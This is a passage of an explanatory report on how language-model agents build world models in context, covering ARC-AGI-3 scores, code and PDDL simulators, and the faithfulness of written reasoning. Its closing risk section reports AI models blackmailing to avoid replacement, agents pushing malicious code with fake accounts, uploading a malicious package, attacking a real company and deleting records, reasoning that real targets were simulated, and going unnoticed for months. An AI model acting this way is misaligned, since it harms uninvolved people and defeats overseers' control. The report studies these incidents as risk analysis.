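OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings from its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to gain from this result, but the organisers broadly accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view that general-purpose settings are fair if every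 customer can use them and the tester reports them along with the cost. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations. Neither contains any information about the games.

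### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table gives its scores on the semi-private games at each reasoning level, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

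At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize staff observed that once a strong model grasps how a game works, it usually carries out the solution in about as few actions as a person does. They had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Some of Astra's advantage probably comes from the scoring, because the model could think without a time limit between moves, while the testers had a 90-minute session and no reward for saving moves. Even so, Astra needed less experience of each game than people did. The better run cost about $18,800, or about $340 per game.

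The gap between the columns is good evidence that Astra's knowledge of these games was mostly in its context rather than its weights. The weights and games were the same in both columns, and only the surviving context differed. If Astra had known the rules from training, losing its earlier reasoning should have mattered much less. The comparison is in effect the remove-the-context test described earlier.

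It is less clear which part of the context mattered. Preserved reasoning, the usual explanation, doesn't fit the bottom row of the table well. The Provider Adapter raised the score by 35.9 points at maximum reasoning effort but by 61.5 points with effort set to none, when there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or a fuller record of earlier moves, may account for much of the gain. ARC Prize published no runs with just one of the two features. The testers also can't check whether the preserved reasoning contains a correct account of the rules, because it is hidden from them.

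The news site TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, objects that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a huge improvement. With reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones. But TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit. The harness couldn't have solved the games, because it contained nothing about them and only let the model keep what it had learned.

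### Later models

ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to 20 November 2026, lists several models close to the maximum score but doesn't state which harness they used. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the organisers' annual results, gives scores on the Standard harness for three of these models.

| Model | Standard | Highest listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
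| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures on the right for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from a Provider Adapter, and Fable's almost certainly does too. These figures no longer distinguish the models. The Standard column still does, because those scores also depend on how well a model chooses what to write down for later. Gemini 4 Argon loses almost half its score when it has to rely on its own notes, and Fable 5.2 loses about a sixth.

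Not all models have this ability. In the same table of results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score similarly on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%), the earlier puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few fixed examples, but very differently on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4% and 2.6%). Different harnesses could explain some of this gap, but it's so large that they are unlikely to explain all of it. Inferring a rule from given examples seems to be a different skill from working out which examples to collect.

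### Practice on similar games

Scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, so companies may have trained their models on games of this kind. The organisers had worried about this from the start. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. When Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. These numbers match the benchmark's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

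Nobody outside the companies can check what Astra trained on, but there is some evidence that models could do well at these games before Astra appeared. The foundation's paper reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one public game without help and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University that let it search its past observations by running code. On another public game, which the harness's designers had not seen, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues later scored 98.98% on all 25 public games with two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They changed only the process around the model, not its weights.

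That result should be discounted somewhat because Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the researchers kept the better score. The games were also public, and according to ARC Prize, a prizewinner in its competition for small open models reported that results on public games were a poor guide to results on hidden ones. Models released after March could also have been trained on similar games. Even so, models that scored in single digits on the official test could apparently reach nearly the same skill, so new training can't account for the whole rise.

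Even if Astra did practise on a million similar games, it would have learned general ways to approach a coloured grid with unknown rules, such as trying each key once, watching for a counter and not trusting the first theory. It would still have to play a particular hidden game to discover that a click pushes a shape in that game. Practice would therefore explain where the skill came from, but the model would not be recalling the rules unless they had been copied from games in the training data, which the designers took care to avoid.

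Such practice might make a model excellent at discovering the rules of turn-based puzzles on a 64-by-64 grid but leave it much less good at learning how an office works, where it has to deal with forms and wait a week for feedback. The scores can't show whether this has happened, but a new family of games in a different format could, if models played it before anyone had time to practise. Entrants in the competition are allowed to build systems specifically for these games, so their results show how far preparation can go. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56% with a system that runs offline.

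### Predicting the game instead of winning it

ARC-AGI-3 measures only whether a player wins and how quickly. A model could win with a partial or slightly wrong idea of the rules, as Opus 4.7 did on the first level of ka59. Many such mistakes show up in later levels, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can predict the results of actions it didn't take.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct test, called WorldTest. The player first explores an environment with no goal or score, without knowing what task will follow, and is then given a task in a related environment. Exploring only what looks useful for winning is therefore risky. The player has to learn how the environment works in general, much as the detour tests described earlier require a map that works for more than one route.

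The researchers applied the method in AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with 129 tasks. In some tasks, the player must work out what was in a hidden part of a sequence of screens. In others, the player must make a plan, and in the rest, the player must notice when a rule of the environment has changed. The last kind comes closest of any task in these benchmarks to testing revision directly, because the player needs a definite expectation to notice that it was wrong. The 517 human participants did better than the three leading language models tested. Giving the models more computing power helped in only some environments.

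Those models are more than a year old and date from when every language model was failing at interactive games, so humans may well have lost their lead. But a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee a high score here. A player can often win without working out everything that could ever happen, and that was the models' weak point in the previous section's study of planning questions.

### Rules that never vary

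In discussing Astra's result, ARC Prize does not call the model a general intelligence, and it points out that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and closed goals.

When a game's rules are deterministic, a player can learn what an action does by trying it once. If a key turns the container once, it will do so every time in the same situation. But if a door sticks and opens only half the time, a player who tries it three times has a one in eight chance of getting through all three times, and may conclude that it always opens. To tell this door from one that opens nine times in ten, the player has to try it many times and keep count. A scoring rule based on the number of actions would penalize this repetition, which ARC-AGI-3 never requires.

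Closed goals also help. The player doesn't know at first what counts as winning, but winning ends the level, so the player soon learns when it has guessed the goal correctly. An agent asked to tidy up a company's customer records gets no such signal, and two reasonable people might disagree about whether the job was done.

The games also don't change while the model is choosing a move, no other player interferes, and some games include an undo key. In the ALFWorld and Coin Collector tests, too, a rejected move left everything as it was and required only another call to the model. Huang and colleagues recommend bold guesses only where failures have such minor consequences, and they give laboratory automation as an example of a task for the conservative planner.

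## World models written in notes and code

A language model's hidden states depend on its weights and the text it can read, so it has to write down anything it works out about a game to keep it. It can write reasoning before a move, notes for later moves, a formal description in PDDL, or a program. Ordinary software can compute the result of an action from a PDDL description or a program, but the model has to predict the result itself when it uses reasoning or notes.

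### Astra's shorthand

GPT-6 Astra kept its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games in a shorthand of its own. ARC Prize published several examples, including these two from the game s5i5:

```
9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The numbers 8, 9, 10 and 14 stand for colours. The first line lists controls by their position on the grid. A click at (39,4) presumably shortens the mechanism of colour 9, a click at (49,18) rotates something, and a click at (59,11) lengthens the mechanism of colour 14. The second line is a plan to extend the colour-8 mechanism to length 3, pull the colour-10 one back to length 2, then shorten the colour-8 one to length 1.

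In another game, wa30, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". This gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying (nothing), and the direction the player faces. Together the three notes contain a state, the effects of some actions and a plan. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and compact.

### Solvers for a maze

Astra also wrote programs when it could run code. ARC Prize tested it in a Duke University harness that Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRO-LONG*. The harness adds each action and the resulting screen to a log file. The log can exceed 300,000 lines, so the model searches it with code instead of rereading it.

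The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote `maze_solver.py` to find routes, then added combat rules in `combat_solver.py` and the patrols' movements in `patrol_solver.py`. Another script, `sync_state.py`, compared predictions with what the game showed. Without this check, a mistake about a patrol's timing could produce a route that is safe in the program but runs into the patrol in the game.

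Other models did this without being told to build a world model. In m0r0, where the player controls two blocks in a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that searched over the positions of both blocks and found routes of more than 50 actions. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

Across the 25 public games, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, 27.2% when it could also search the text, 38.3% with Python and 41.2% when it could also write and edit files. Deleting its files after every turn barely changed the 41.2% score. The saved solvers therefore mattered less than the log and the ability to compute with it, although code from earlier turns could still have been in the model's context.

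### From a record to a simulator

The six rooms can show how a model turns a record into a simulator. Suppose one door now behaves oddly, and the log reads:

```
dax, go to wug  ->  wug
wug, go to fep  ->  fep
fep, go to wug  ->  fep     (the door does not open)
```

1. **Observe.** The software saves each state, action and result.
2. **Write a transition function.** The model's first draft assumes that doors work both ways:

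```
def step(room, target):
    if (room, target) in DOORS or (target, room) in DOORS:
        return target
    return room
```

3. **Test it on the log.** The function gets the first two lines right but predicts wug for the third, where the log has fep.
4. **Repair it.** The model reads the mismatch and changes the function, perhaps by making the door between wug and fep one-way.
5. **Search.** A search program tries sequences of actions inside the function until one reaches the goal, which uses up no moves in the real game.
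6. **Act and compare.** The agent carries out the plan and stops as soon as a result differs from the prediction. The surprise goes into the log, and the loop starts again.

A function can pass the test in step 3 and still be wrong. This log fits a one-way door, but it also fits a rule that every door locks after one use. The two rules give different predictions about whether the door between dax and wug will open a second time, and the log doesn't contain that case.

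*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that runs the whole loop. The program has to reproduce the recorded screens exactly. A program could do that by listing the screens, like the lookup table at the bottom of Andreas's scale, so the software also repeatedly prompts the model to replace special cases with general rules. With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games.

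### WorldCoder

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write Python models of small grid worlds. Each program had to reproduce every recorded transition and reward, and also predict that some sequence of actions would earn a reward. The second requirement, which they call optimism, makes the agent explore. For example, if the goal is to open a door with a key that the agent has never found, the program may include a reward for touching the key, which gives the agent a reason to look for it. If touching the key earns no reward, the program will fail to match the agent's next observations.

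GPT-4 often needed several attempts, so the system kept all its drafts and had to choose which to repair next. It estimated the chance that a repair would succeed as:

```
(1 + 5h) / (7 + f)
```

h is the share of the record that the draft reproduces, and f is the number of failed repairs so far. A draft that reproduces 60% of the record starts at 0.57 and falls to 0.40 after three failed repairs. A draft that reproduces 40% and has had no repair attempts is at 0.43, so it becomes the better choice. The system chose partly at random so that it didn't depend too heavily on these estimates.

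In Sokoban, WorldCoder had a working program after 50 actions, while conventional reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. As Tang, Key and Ellis acknowledge, GPT-4's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Sokoban, so this isn't clean evidence of learning from context. But with the same training, GPT-4 solved only about 15% of basic levels when it chose moves directly. WorldCoder still failed on levels with five or more boxes because its planner could not search far enough.

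### When the rules come with the game

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to two-player games. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in English and records of five games, and wrote a program that implemented the rules. Each recorded move became a test, and the model repaired the program until it passed every test or the budget ran out. A standard search method then chose each move by simulating 1,000 continuations in the program.

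The study used ten games, four of them invented for it. In nine of the ten, search using the program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as the same search using the real game's code, so errors in the program had little effect on its play.

Gin rummy was the clearest failure. After 500 calls to the model, the program still predicted only 75% or 79% of the moves in new games correctly (the paper gives both figures). It did well against Gemini mostly because Gemini played badly.

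Passing every test doesn't make a program good enough to plan with. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a tie-break rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule could pass every test drawn from random play, and a player who searched with it scored 40.4% against an opponent with the real rules. An equal match would have given about 49.5%. The expected harm is:

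```
cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)^N
```

Here r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. With r = 0.025, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time. Choosing better games helps more than adding random ones. In another game, a faulty program passed a test of 2,000 random games but failed when a competent player's game replaced one of them.

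Aguilar Martín also left the tie-break out of the written rules and gave the models examples of it in play. The models didn't infer the rule, and he concludes that they translate rules into code rather than infer them. That conclusion is too broad, since the ARC-AGI-3 agents receive no rules and have to infer them. He spent about $2 on model calls for the whole study and usually allowed at most five repairs, while Rodionov's agents typically worked on one game for more than four hours and chose their own experiments.

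### How much the program adds

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether keeping a simulator helps. One group of agents had to maintain only a written description of the game. A second group also had to maintain a program that simulated it, and a third had to simplify that program and test it against the record too. The table gives their scores on the public games.

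| Model and reasoning effort | Description | Plus program | Plus simplifying and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | not tested | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0% | not tested | 98.8% |

An untested program performed worse than a description in three of the four comparisons. The full treatment always performed best, but it used roughly two to three times as many tokens, and its lead was small for the strongest models. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 183 levels while maintaining only a description, and it took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

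The study shows that a strong model can do without a permanent simulator. It doesn't show that Sol could play from prose alone, because every agent could run Python and write throwaway scripts. Each agent also played each game only once, and Sol came out after the games were public.

### Translation into PDDL

A model can also describe a task in PDDL and leave the search to a symbolic planner. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 in seven robot-planning domains. An expert supplied the file of actions, GPT-4 wrote the task file from an English description, and the planner found the plan. In Blocksworld, LLM+P found the shortest plan for 90% of tasks, compared with at most 20% when GPT-4 planned by itself. Without a worked example in the prompt, LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain. In one such attempt, GPT-4 invented a fact called "empty" and omitted the fact that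 one of the blocks was on the table.

Many planners are sound and complete, which means that every plan they return is valid and that, given enough time, they will find a plan if one exists. But this guarantee only covers the environment as the file describes it. Suppose a description of the six rooms includes a locked door between wug and fep, but the translation omits the lock. The planner will return "go to wug, go to fep", which is provably the shortest plan for the file but fails at the second move.

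*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a planner reliably exposes mistakes that make a file invalid or unsolvable. But a planner can't detect that a valid, solvable file describes the wrong task. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found that files often passed every automatic check, including a review by a language model, without matching the reference version of the task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Some mismatches may be harmless, because two different files can describe the same task, but others clearly are not. For example, *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that models wrote goals even for requests that the domain could not express or achieve.

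Running the plan in a separate simulation is a better test. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) had a model write both files from descriptions that left out the actions' preconditions and effects. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with 74.5% when the model planned directly in a chain of thought. Direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest one.

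PDDLCoder failed on eleven problems. It found no plan for two, and its plans for the other nine didn't work in the simulation. A typical mistake occurred in a domain where a robot arm moves rings between pegs. Models often wrote rules that let the arm take a ring from under another, which the description didn't explicitly rule out. A second model caught many of these mistakes by comparing the plan with the description. Without the second model, success in that domain fell from 93% to 40%.

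Standard tests may also make translation look easier than it is, because their descriptions often match the PDDL almost line by line. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions that expand into very large PDDL files, and models often failed to translate them. Results improved when the model wrote a program to generate the file.

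### Whose world model is it?

Tang, Key and Ellis hold that GPT-4 builds a simulation of the world and doesn't itself need to simulate the world. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, similarly describes code as a way to move the world model out of the network and into something people can inspect and rerun. On this view, notes and programs are tools that make up for a missing internal model. The opposing view is that nobody can write a correct simulator without already understanding the rules. Dainese, Merler and colleagues, who also had language models write simulators, give this view some support. They say the task requires, among other things, understanding complex instructions and writing exact code with non-trivial logic.

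I think each view is right about a different part of the work, which consists of finding the rules, storing them and computing what follows from them. A program takes over the storage and the computing, but the language model still has to propose the rules. How much credit the model deserves depends partly on how many of its drafts the tests rejected. In the study by Lehrach and colleagues, an invented game called Quadranto took an average of six calls to the model, and another, Hand of war, took 144, so the tests contributed much more in the second case.

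Even a correct first draft can be weak evidence of understanding if the prompt contained the rules, because a model can translate rules into code one sentence at a time without foreseeing how they interact. The ARC-AGI-3 programs are stronger evidence because the models weren't given the rules. But having an accurate simulator doesn't by itself show that a model worked out the rules. In an early version of Rodionov's harness, an agent appears to have obtained a perfect simulator by starting a second copy of the game to try out moves.

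Astra's notes fit the definition of an in-context world model that this report has used so far, as long as Astra consults them when it chooses a move, because it builds them from context and has to work out their consequences itself. When a solver computes the consequences, the definition fits the model and solver together better than the model alone.

Several experiments could help settle how much of the world model is inside the language model. Researchers could give a language model the record of a game and ask what an untried action would do, without letting it write or run anything. Correct answers would show that it can predict without an external model. Researchers could also edit one rule in its notes, as in the test suggested earlier for written maps. In an open-weight model, they could look for the predicted result of a move in the hidden states before any program runs, erase it,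 and check whether the model then writes worse code. Rodionov's description-only agents come closest to the first experiment, but they could still use Python.

### Does the writing show how the model chose?

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model might write a plausible explanation for a move that it chose in a different way. It might also ignore what it wrote, as Gemini 3 did in the number-guessing game described earlier.

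Programs have an advantage because, when a search program chooses an action by running a simulator, the simulator did help produce that action, and anyone can run it again. But Rodionov's agents could also send moves straight to the game, and the software didn't check how their programs contributed to each move. A correct simulator in an agent's folder therefore doesn't prove that the agent used it. Comparing each move with the planner's output would be a simple way to check.

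Astra's scores rose sharply with the Provider Adapter, which also preserved its hidden reasoning, so its visible notes probably left out some of the information it used. The hidden reasoning could contain the same rules in more detail or quite different ones.

Written steps are most likely to matter when a model can't solve a problem without them, such as when the problem needs more sequential steps than the model's layers allow. On an easier problem, the model may have settled on an answer before it starts to write. Researchers can test for this by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer, or by inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after a planted mistake, the model may not have relied on the written steps, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

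Those tests show whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, but not whether the reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. To check this, researchers can add a known influence to the prompt. For example, they might tell a model that most travellers from dax to fep go through toma, which is the longer route. If the model then chooses toma without mentioning the other travellers in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out part of why it chose that route.

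## What in-context planning implies for risk from AI agents

An AI agent acts through software that lets it send emails, run code or change records, so a plan it makes from its context can affect people who never took part in the conversation. The worry about such plans depends on four premises:

1. An agent learns about its workplace mostly from its context.
2. A capable agent can model that workplace well enough to plan in it.
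3. Some agents will pursue aims that their users reject.
4. Their plans may succeed before people notice.

If all four are true, a firm gets little protection from the model having learned nothing about it in training, because the agent's ordinary work gives it the details it would need for a harmful plan.

### What an agent can find out

The first premise is the easiest to defend, because public training text leaves out a workplace's private details. An agent has to read them, and it may also infer things nobody meant to tell it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of its research platform. The institute reports that, despite some initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's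 research.

The best objection is that the context leaves out much of what a harmful plan depends on, such as who reads the logs and how a colleague would react to an odd request. Employers can also keep sensitive material away from an agent, although the OpenClaw test suggests that this is harder than it sounds. General knowledge from training supplies some of the missing information.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

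The best-known evidence for the second and third premises is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model controlled an email account at a simulated company (TechTalks, *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment*, 2025). The company didn't exist, so the model could know about it only from the prompt and the emails. The model had a harmless business goal, then learned either that an updated version would replace it or that the company's new direction conflicted with that goal.

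The blackmail scenario came from an earlier test of Claude Opus 4. Willison's blog post, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's description of it. Some emails implied that the model would soon go offline, and others that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. The model had to connect these facts and see that a threat might stop the replacement. In one version of the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

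These rates are weaker evidence of planning than they look. The plan needs only one step of foresight, and blackmail over an affair is a familiar plot, so a model could take the plan from stories it was trained on and fill in the names. A more revealing test would change the emails so that the person with the secret had no say over the replacement. A model that had worked out who could do what would then have no reason to threaten them. The planning and game results described earlier, such as GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps, are better evidence for the second premise. The best objection is that those environments had fixed rules and no other people, whereas a plan in an office depends on colleagues who may refuse, forget or ask questions.

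Critics of the study also object that the scenarios were contrived, which bears on the third premise. According to the highlights reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, models took harmful actions when these were the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. A deployed agent can usually ask for help, object or fail. Anthropic acknowledged that it had pushed the models towards a choice between failure and harm, and had placed the important clues close together.

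A stronger form of the objection is that the models were playing along with an obvious fiction. Evidence against this comes from an Anthropic variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusions, but a model that was only playing along should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was in a test.

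Later tests were more reassuring. In November 2025, UK AISI found no sabotage in simulated tests of three Claude models, but warned that a model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed cases of four frontier models sabotaging research. In July 2026, however, a model that UK AISI was testing attacked real people.

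### An attack on a real software project

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

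XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that the target system downloaded software from GitHub, so it searched there for related projects. It chose one without properly checking that the project had anything to do with the exercise, submitted malicious code to it, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, a real developer, to accept the code. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious, but Mythos 5 kept trying until it ran out of tokens. The maintainer never accepted the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

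This run is mixed evidence for the second premise. The agent found a project it had not been told about, researched the people behind it and adapted its approach when they objected, all in a much richer environment than a mailbox with a few planted emails. But its plan depended on an assumed link between the project and the exercise, and it failed because people did not behave as the agent needed them to.

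The run also suggests weakening the third premise. Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned aim of capturing the flag, and Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four other incidents likewise found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The evidence is therefore much better for the weaker claim that some agents will use means their users reject. That claim is enough for the argument, because a maintainer who runs malicious code suffers the same harm whatever the agent's ultimate goal was.

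The best objection to the weaker claim is that the testers caused the behavior. Some of the instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with this error. But UK AISI reports that agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Workplaces also give people impossible tasks by mistake, so a model that behaves well only when its instructions are sound would still be a problem.

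### Sixteen corrections

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it believed this, it attacked mainly because it was mistaken about its surroundings, and correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at the institute.

The researchers started with the harness's summary of the run so far, taken from just before the model submitted its code. The summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so it could carry a mistaken label from one stretch of the run to the next. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones and inserted as many as 16 corrections stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. From each edited summary, they either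 let the model continue the task or asked it about the situation. A simulator with no internet access produced the results of the model's actions.

After about four corrections, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its conduct didn't change, and even with all 16 corrections in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it continued in three of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore usually stopped the attack, even though facts that should have led to the same decision had not.

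This resembles the inert maps in the experiments with grids of words. The evidence here is only behavioural, but the model could state a fact when asked and still failed to act on it. A planner that represents its surroundings accurately is not safe if it ignores the relevant part when choosing what to do.

There are at least two explanations. The simpler one is that the model never considered the question while it worked. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm, and a direct question about harm prompts the model to consider it. The researchers favour "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to finish the task. They cite 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all for the view that the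 maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It also sometimes treated a date in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world, although the year was 2026.

The bad arguments all favored one side, but this is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems. The maintainer was real, so arguments for that conclusion would tend to be valid, and all the bad arguments would fall on the other side even without a motive. A better test would use a target that really is simulated and that the model is permitted to act on. A model that favors convenient conclusions should then make few mistakes, while one that is just bad at judging evidence should sometimes conclude that the target is real.

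Anthropic found something similar in another Mythos 5 run, in which the prompt said there was no internet access but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while describing its environment as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result on its own, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Part of this difference may be innocent, because the copies did not see the earlier context, which included the false statement about the internet. Edits that made it more apparent that the internet was real did little to change the model's conduct, but unambiguous evidence made it stop.

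The model's view of its situation did eventually affect what it did, but only after far more evidence than it should have needed. One difficulty with both sets of experiments is that the replays were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. XenoSpectrum also reports that recognising harm early made models less likely to attack, but that they almost never stopped an attack once they had begun. The institute's replays started with the attack already under way, which may be when it is hardest for a model to stop.

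### The wrong company

An agent can also do damage because its model of its surroundings is wrong, even if it doesn't ignore anything it knows. In one incident that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find information on the systems of a fictional company. A real company had a similar name, and the exercise network was connected to the internet by mistake. The agent attacked the real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

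Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the company was real. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. The prompt's statement that there was no internet access gave this inference some support, but the agent almost never questioned it. It made the same mistake in all four runs in the incident, so comparing plans from several copies of the agent would not have exposed the error.

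Feedback from the environment wouldn't have exposed the mistake either. An agent that compares predictions with results can discover that a door is locked or that a patrol moves faster than expected. But here the computers responded much as the agent needed. The mistake was about permission, which didn't affect any result on the screen. Ordinary software has the same weakness. If a firm has a database called "orders" on both its test server and its live server, a command to delete old records will work on either.

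The remedy also differs from the one for Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Better information about what is authorised can therefore prevent this kind of accident, and so can requiring the agent to check with a person before it does anything irreversible.

More capable models may also make fewer such mistakes. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, the failure rate on a test of destructive actions was 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model. But planning skill makes each remaining mistake more damaging, because an agent that is wrong about who owns a system can only do damage there if it can get in.

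### Three days and seven months

The main evidence for the fourth premise is how long the incidents went unnoticed. The unsanctioned actions in the institute's test took place between 25 and 28 July. Staff discovered them when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and then shut everything down within about an hour. UK AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

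Anthropic took much longer to find one of its four incidents, which happened in January 2026. The company found it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant set. In the PyPI incident, 15 systems installed the malicious package before anyone at Anthropic knew of it, and the agent carried out part of its plan by using credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

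The best objection is that these tests ran without the usual protections. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its public version of the same model, would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being caught, but it lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

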